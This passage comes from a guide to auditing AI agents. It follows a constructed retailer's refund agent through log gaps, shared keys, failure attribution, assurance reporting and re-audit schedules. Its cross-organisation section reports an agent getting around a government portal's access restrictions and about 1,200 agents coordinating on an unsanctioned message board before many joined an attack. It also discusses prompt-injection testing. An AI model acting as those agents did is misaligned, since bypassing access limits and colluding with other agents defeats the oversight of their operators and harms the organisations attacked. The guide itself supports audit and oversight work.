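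The agent therefore made 4,179 of the 4,192 payments, and its log omits three of them, so the claim that the log contains every refund the agent paid is false. Three customers also received their money twice. To prevent both problems, the harness should write a log entry before each call and reuse the identifier when it retries, and the payment system should reject a second payment with the same identifier.

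A random sample of 60 payments would have missed all 16 about 79% of the time ((1 − 16/4,192)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.79) and all three duplicates 96% of the time. For a 95% chance of including at least one duplicate, the auditors would have had to sample about 2,650 payments, nearly two-thirds of the ledger.

Someone who reviewed only the logs might have spent days looking for a fault that made the harness drop 16 entries, when it had dropped three. The shared key accounts for the other 13. It also made the usage report and the log of order lookups ambiguous, and it explains why staff hesitated to revoke the key when the auditors asked them during the drill what would happen to the batch job. The retailer can correct the problems caused by the shared key by giving the batch job its own credential.

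### Whether the available records are enough

The retailer's ledger contained every payment but didn't show which program had made the 16. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests how misleading it can be to assume that a record is sufficient because it exists. Its 64 synthetic cases combine eight kinds of record with eight conditions. One condition leaves the record complete, and the others damage it, for example by removing the delegation, the policy, or the model and prompt versions, or by making the identities conflict.

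For each case, there are eight things to establish:

- who acted
- on whose authority
- what the action was and where its limits lay
- which policy applied
- what the decision was based on
- which data or resources it touched
- which versions were in use
- how strongly the evidence is protected

Only the eight complete cases out of 64 had enough evidence. A rule that accepted any case with a trace approved 56 cases and was wrong about 48, or 75% of the total. A rule that looked for valid formatting did equally badly. A rule that looked for a ledger was wrong about 32 cases, or 50%. All three rules failed every time the delegation or policy was missing or the identities conflicted.

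Solozobov deliberately damaged seven-eighths of the cases, so these percentages don't estimate how often real records fall short. A rule that approved everything would have been wrong 87.5% of the time. Two stricter rules approved no insufficient cases. One required four types of document, and the other checked each record against the rules for its own type. Solozobov's own method, which examines each property separately, also approved none, but it classified only 56% of the individual properties correctly. The benchmark gives good reason to think that having a trace isn't enough, but it doesn't establish that checking every property works better than a strict validator.

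*Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the underlying method for judging whether evidence is sufficient to answer a particular question, since a log may show what an agent did without showing who authorised it. The method covers only agents that act for a single person or organisation, so it doesn't specify what evidence a case with several independent parties would need.

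*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests having reviewers reconstruct a sample of completed cases, including what evidence the agents used and where someone could have intervened. The auditors measure how accurate the reviewers are, how long they take, which handovers they miss and how confident they feel. The retailer could run this test with cases from the test copy, where the auditors already know the answers.

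### Finding the agent and step that went wrong

Even with a complete record, it can be hard to tell which of several agents caused a failure. Researchers have tried to automate this, testing their methods on failed runs that experts have labelled. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) has the best results so far for finding the exact step where a run went wrong on Who&When, a widely used benchmark. Three earlier methods were slightly better at naming the responsible agent on one of the benchmark's two sets of runs, the 126 by automatically assembled teams.

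The EMFA method starts at the step where the failure became visible and traces back through the earlier steps that supplied its information. It then traces forward again, marking where an error entered, spread or was corrected. A separate search looks for agents that repeated themselves without making progress. Together, the two searches produce up to four suspects, and a language model judges which correction would have prevented the failure.

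*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how much the record matters. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three agent systems and includes everything each agent received, as well as what it produced.

| Test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| EMFA, 58 runs of a hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| EMFA, 126 runs of automatically assembled teams | 66.7% | 50.0% |
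| TraceElephant, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The comparison within TraceElephant is the most useful for an auditor. The method found the correct step little more than half as often when it lacked the agents' inputs and the description of the system, which is a strong reason to save the complete context of each run. Rerunning the system from suspected steps helped much less than having that information.

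The method behind the TraceElephant results was also given the correct answer to each task. Without it, accuracy with full records fell to 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step. Auditors often know what should have happened because a policy specifies it, but they may not know what a good answer to a research task would have been. Most of these tests used older models, including GPT-4o for EMFA's main results, so newer models may do better.

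Tracing a failure is difficult partly because auditors must decide what counts as its cause. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it. TraceElephant attributes the failure to the checker, because the run could still have succeeded until that point. Who&When attributes it to the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run, which would usually be the invention. Both rules are reasonable, so auditors should choose one before they investigate, especially if different teams own the two agents. At these error rates, they can treat an automated attribution as a lead but not as a finding.

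### Cases that cross organisations

A trace may lead to a record that belongs to someone else. If a customer's AI assistant wrote the refund ticket, the retailer can trace the ticket to the customer's account but can't see what the customer told the assistant. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this problem a broken attribution chain, in which each organisation holds part of the record and the parts aren't linked. For organisations that work together regularly, it recommends shared identities, a shared log that reveals tampering, and a signature from each participant on its own part. A signature stops a participant from later presenting a different version, but it doesn't prove that the recorded action happened.

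Without such arrangements, the affected organisation may not know whom to ask. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) gives dates for two incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July. In Australia, an agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on a government portal on 18 June. Services Australia, the agency responsible, learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. An organisation that deletes its logs after 60 days would by then have had no logs of the incident to match with OpenAI's records.

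The Hugging Face case also shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility among many agents. According to Goli, an investigation by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Investigators may be able to establish what each agent did without finding one message that caused the whole attack.

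### What it costs to join the records

Most of the cost of tracing cases is staff time spent obtaining the records, converting times and formats, and examining cases that don't match; computing time is a small part. The retailer's comparison of the log and ledger left 20 unmatched cases (16 unlogged payments and four logged refunds that were never paid), which would take ten hours to examine at half an hour each. If missing identifiers had left 5% of the 4,192 payments ambiguous, the auditors would have needed more than 100 hours to examine about 210 cases. Adding a correlation identifier to each call costs much less than paying for those hours at every audit.

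Joining records also creates a privacy risk, because the combined file links customers' complaints, purchases and payments to the names of the staff who approved them. Auditors can reduce that risk by keeping only identifiers and comparison results in the joined file, and reading ticket text in its original system when necessary.

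## Reporting findings and deciding when to audit again

After the audit, someone at the constructed retailer has to fix what the auditors found. For the refund agent's shared key, that person needs to know which rule the key breaks, how the auditors know, and what would count as a fix. Each written finding therefore has eight parts. The finding on the shared key, in a report dated 30 October 2026, reads as follows.

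| Part | Finding on the shared key |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Two requirements that the auditors and the agent's owner agreed on beforehand: each program has its own credential, and every credential expires |
| Condition | In September 2026, the refund agent and the nightly batch job used one key, which never expires and carries 23 permissions. Neither program used 14 of them in the 90 days to 30 September |
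| Evidence | Token requests from two machines in the authorization server's log; the usage report; 13 payments that match the batch job's list |
| Cause | The employee who set up the batch job reused the agent's key, and no check prevents this |
| Consequence | The ledger can't show which program paid, staff hesitate to revoke the key, and anyone who copied it could keep obtaining tokens |
| Remedy | Give the batch job its own credential, replace the agent's key with one that expires, remove permissions that nobody can justify, and block the reuse of keys |
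| Owner | Head of payments engineering |
| Date | 13 November for the batch job's credential, 30 November for the rest |

The cause is easy to get wrong. "Two programs shared a key" only repeats the condition. If a retailer replaced the key without adding a check, it might soon have another shared key.

The worksheet in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* has a further field for what the audit can't establish. Here, that would include whether somebody copied the key before September and hasn't used it yet. AIUC recommends that a report also state the risk that remains after the remedy. It leaves the organisation, not the assessor, to decide whether to accept that risk.

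### Rating severity

Auditors can score each finding from 1 to 3 on possible harm, likelihood and detectability. Companies that follow AIUC-1 should grade severity consistently but can choose their own scale, so the retailer's auditors write one.

| Points | Possible harm | Likelihood | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small and easy to undo | Needs several unlikely events | An alert would reach someone the same day |
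| 2 | Costly to undo | Could happen within a year | A routine check would find it within a month |
| 3 | Large, or impossible to undo | Happened during the audit period | Nobody would notice without an audit |

The harm score should reflect what a fault makes possible, not just what it cost in September. All five customers who received unapproved refunds may have deserved the money, but the same gap could let through a much larger payment. AIUC suggests measures that can help with this score, such as the highest value and speed of the payments an agent can make. For detectability, Nian and colleagues propose measuring the time from a violation until someone establishes that it happened. If the agent paid an unapproved refund on 9 September and the auditors identified it on 7 October, that time was 28 days.

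| Finding | Harm | Likelihood | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment system pays refunds above €200 without a grant | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two programs share a key that never expires | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| The harness pays twice when a confirmation comes late | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Multiplying the three scores is common, but it can rank a minor problem above a severe one. An unlikely fault that could empty the refund account, but would trigger an alert at once, scores 3 × 1 × 1 = 3, while the double payments score 1 × 3 × 3 = 9. Auditors can avoid this by sorting findings by harm first and using the other two scores only to break ties.

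### Why a lost log is a separate finding

The auditors report five of September's 310 large refunds as breaches of the approval rule. Another three were made during the hour whose grant log was lost. The auditors don't call these breaches, because that would accuse the retailer of something nobody has proved.

The lost hour is still a fault, but it breaks the rule on keeping records rather than the rule on approvals, and it probably has a different cause and owner. A backup of the grant log might fix it, but better approval checks wouldn't.

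### What the auditors can conclude overall

Readers can't tell from a list of findings how much confidence the whole audit supports. Accountants have standard wording for this. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, 2013) distinguishes two levels of assurance.

For reasonable assurance, practitioners do enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. They then state the conclusion positively, for example that in their opinion the retailer followed its refund rule in all material respects. For limited assurance, they do less work, perhaps interviewing the engineers and checking a few dozen refunds, and accept a higher risk. They report only that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the retailer broke the rule. The report must state that this assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance, so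 that readers don't confuse the two.

One report can give reasonable assurance on some matters and limited assurance on others. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) include a combined example, and this approach suits agents well. Auditors who have checked every large refund might give reasonable assurance about approvals but only limited assurance about prompt injection, because an attacker can always try wording the auditors didn't try.

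At either level, the conclusion takes one of four forms.

| Form | When practitioners use it | Example for the refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | They have enough evidence and found no material error | All 310 large refunds have valid approvals |
| Qualified | An error or a gap in the evidence is material, but its effects are limited | Five refunds lack approval, and three fall in the lost hour |
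| Adverse | A material error has pervasive effects | 200 of the 310 refunds lack approval |
| Disclaimer | A gap in the evidence could have material and pervasive effects | The grant log for the whole month is lost |

Effects are pervasive if they extend beyond specific aspects of the subject or affect a substantial proportion of it. For September, a qualified conclusion seems right, stating that the retailer followed its rule except for the five refunds and the possible effects of the lost hour. The IAASB requires a clear description of both exceptions.

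The records still contradict the retailer's claim about *every* large refund. To reach an assurance conclusion, practitioners also judge whether the exceptions are large or serious enough to matter to readers.

The retailer's internal auditors can use these forms, but they shouldn't say they followed ISAE 3000 unless they meet its requirements on ethics, independence and quality control. The IAASB warns that vague phrases such as "performed by reference to ISAE 3000" may mislead readers.

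A consultant's checklist score is weaker evidence than an assurance conclusion. The client and the consultant agree on the nature and scope of consulting work, which is generally for the client's use only. Suppose the retailer passes 46 of 50 items and advertises a score of 92%. The score would be the same whether the four failures were outdated diagrams or included the payment system's failure to check approvals. It also doesn't show what period was covered or what evidence supports each answer. A checklist is useful for preparing for an audit, but a buyer should ask for the report behind the score. Similarly, the IAASB doesn't allow practitioners to express a conclusion with a symbol unless the written report is readily available with it.

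### The evidence file

Under ISAE 3000, an experienced practitioner with no previous connection to the audit should be able to understand from the file what the auditors did, what they found and how they reached their conclusions. Repeating the work also requires the data, the programs and the exact test conditions.

| Area | Records to keep | What a reader needs to repeat the test |
|---|---|---|
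| Credentials | Directory export and its history, issuer's records, usage report | Each forbidden call, the response, and the test copy's permissions |
| Inputs | List of channels, saved contexts, results for each channel | The wording of each planted instruction, the tickets, the model version and the number of trials |
| Outputs | Payment ledger, approval records, approval screens as staff saw them | The matching rules, and how the auditors drew any sample |
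| Logs | Agent log, hashes, signatures, outside timestamps | The matching program, and an explanation of all 20 unmatched cases |
| Incident response | Drill script, times from each system, staff decisions | The auditors' own list of the false refunds |

A reader who reruns the matching program on the same data should get the same 20 cases. The injection trials won't produce identical replies, so the reader should compare success rates instead. If the provider has withdrawn the model, nobody can repeat those trials, and the saved replies are the only evidence.

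The file must also show how the auditors dealt with any information that conflicted with their conclusion. Under ISAE 3000, firms ordinarily finish assembling the file within 60 days of the report and keep it for at least five years. Anyone who changes it later has to record the reason, the date and their name. The retailer may delete the text of customers' complaints and bank statements sooner, because five years is a long time to keep it, after which readers can't repeat the tests that depend on it.

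### The Auditability Card and what to publish

Most of the evidence file has to stay private, but an organisation can still tell outsiders what its records can establish. Nian and colleagues propose a short public form for this, the Auditability Card. Five of its questions each cover one of their five dimensions of auditability, and the last covers what happens when logs are missing. The refund agent's card for September might read as follows.

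| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls with their arguments and results, except some payments that the harness repeated |
| Which phases of a run does it cover? | Calls and approvals, but not every retry |
| Which policies can a program check? | The €200 approval rule |
| What chain of responsibility is available? | Ticket, agent and approver for large refunds, but the key doesn't distinguish the agent from a batch job |
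| What protects the record? | A hash chain and signatures |
| What happens when logs are missing? | The payment ledger and mail log remain, but nobody can reconstruct lost approvals |

The card is partly meant to disclose gaps. Nian and colleagues filled in an example card for Aegis, their own checkpoint for tool calls, and acknowledged that Aegis has no built-in way to recover missing logs. The card describes an agent's records rather than its behaviour, so an agent that pays the wrong customers but logs every payment could have an excellent card. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* therefore recommends publishing the card beside the specific claim the records are meant to support.

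The retailer can safely publish the agent's version, the audit period, the criteria, the conclusion, and the number and severity of the exceptions. It should withhold keys, customer and staff names, alert thresholds, and the wording of any injection that worked. It can describe an unrepaired weakness in general terms until the repair passes its test. It can also publish a hash of the full report, so a buyer who later receives a copy under a confidentiality agreement can check that it is the same document.

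AIUC-1 advises companies to limit what they disclose about their systems, including performance metrics. That is reasonable for details that would help an attacker, but companies can also use secrecy as an excuse to omit other findings. A finding such as "five of 310 large refunds lacked approval" would not help anyone break in, and a summary that left it out would mislead buyers.

### Checking that a remedy worked

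A closed ticket shows that somebody changed something, but not that the change worked, so auditors repeat the failed test under the same conditions. For the shared key, they confirm that both programs work with their new credentials, then try the old key to check that every system rejects it. They also check whether the next month's ledger distinguishes between the two programs.

When auditors retest a fix, they should vary the test slightly, because the developer may have fixed only the case in the report. If the payment system now refuses an unapproved payment of €200.01, they also try €300. If the fix was for an injection weakness, they reword the injected text, since a filter might block only the original wording.

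These tests show that the new control works on the day they are run, but it takes longer to show that it keeps working. In September, 5 of 310 large refunds (1.6%) lacked a valid approval. If the repair had changed nothing and failures were independent, there would still be about a 38% chance that the next 60 large refunds all had valid approvals ((1 − 5/310)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.38). To bring that chance down to 5%, the auditors would need to see about 185 large refunds in a row with valid approvals, and the agent would take around 18 days to process that many.

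If the owner decides not to fix a fault, the auditors record who accepted the risk, why, and when the acceptance expires.

### What should trigger a new audit

A change to the agent can invalidate some test results but not others. AIUC lists changes that should prompt a reassessment and generally prefers to repeat only the affected tests, if the organisation can show which parts the change didn't affect.

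| Trigger | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Injection trials, a review of the agent's messages, and what it does after a refusal |
| New tool | Credentials, forbidden calls, paths by which data can leave, and log fields |
| New permission or higher limit | Forbidden calls, approvals, and the possible loss during an incident |
| New data source | Channels, injection trials, and the data that reaches the model |
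| Incident or near-miss | The control that failed, and any other control with the same weakness |

For example, if the payment system enforces a refund limit, changing the model doesn't affect that limit, so the earlier test result still holds. But if only the agent's instructions forbid large refunds, the auditors have to test again with every new model. Putting limits in the receiving systems therefore also reduces the testing needed in later audits.

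Some changes are too large to check by repeating a few tests. Before letting the refund agent approve loans, the retailer would need to reconsider the whole deployment.

People forget to report changes, so the release process should detect them. ISACA's article on agents recommends keeping an agent's logic under version control and auditing it like any other business code. A program can compare hashes of the files in use with those the auditors saved and alert the auditors to any difference. This check won't detect a provider's changes to a hosted model, which is one reason to test at regular intervals too.

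### Yearly audits and continuous checks

Certification schemes differ widely in how often they require reassessment. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, an AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months, and the company must pass technical tests at least every three months to keep it. These include third-party tests for unauthorised tool calls and made-up answers. The standard also calls for quarterly attack tests and reviews of staff access. Zeltser, who writes about security certifications, advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

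ISO/IEC 42001 certificates last three years, with surveillance audits about once a year, according to StartISO's training course *Module 5*. The rules for the bodies that issue them also cover special audits and the suspension or withdrawal of a certificate (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*). Under the EU AI Act, certificates from notified bodies can last up to four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in regulated products (rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44 Certificates*).

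Even three months between tests can be too long, since Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 after ten weeks. If faults begin at random times and every check finds them, a fault goes undetected for an average of six months with a yearly audit, about six and a half weeks with a quarterly test, and half a day with a daily check.

The retailer could run a program every night that matches the payment ledger with the agent log and the approval records. In September, it would have reported each unapproved refund and double payment by the next morning. It would also have flagged the batch job's 13 payments, although a person would still have had to work out where they came from.

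However, a nightly program can't check whether managers read the requests they approve, or whether staff could stop the agent on a Sunday night. The program may also stop working without anyone noticing, so auditors can plant a false mismatch every month and check that the alert arrives. They should also find out who can edit the program's rules, because the team that runs the agent might be tempted to silence an inconvenient alert. A sensible schedule for the refund agent would combine nightly matching, targeted tests after each change and a full audit once a year.

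### Whether a report can stay true

One objection to auditing agents is that they change too fast for any report to stay accurate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes rapid gains in agents' abilities since late 2024, and a retailer may change its agent's prompt or tools between model releases. By the time the board reads the report covering September, the retailer may be using a different agent.

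Auditors can tie each conclusion to a version and a period. For example, the finding "Version 3.2.0 of the refund agent paid five large refunds without valid approval in September 2026" will still be true in 2030. Under ISAE 3000, practitioners ordinarily limit their conclusions about a process to the period examined, and they give no assurance that the process will keep working afterwards. Investors use financial audits despite the same limitation.

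This reply answers only part of the objection, because a buyer wants to know about the agent that will handle next month's refunds. A dated status record helps because the buyer can compare the configuration it describes with the one in use and see which results still apply. AIUC suggests listing the configuration, the tests and their dates, the open findings and the changes that require reassessment. The record should also state whether the agent is approved, restricted, suspended or due for reassessment.

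The comparison works less well for an agent with memory. The refund agent adds ticket summaries to its memory every day, so its behaviour could change while its version number stays the same. The status record should therefore include the date of the last memory test, and the retailer should repeat that test more often than the others.
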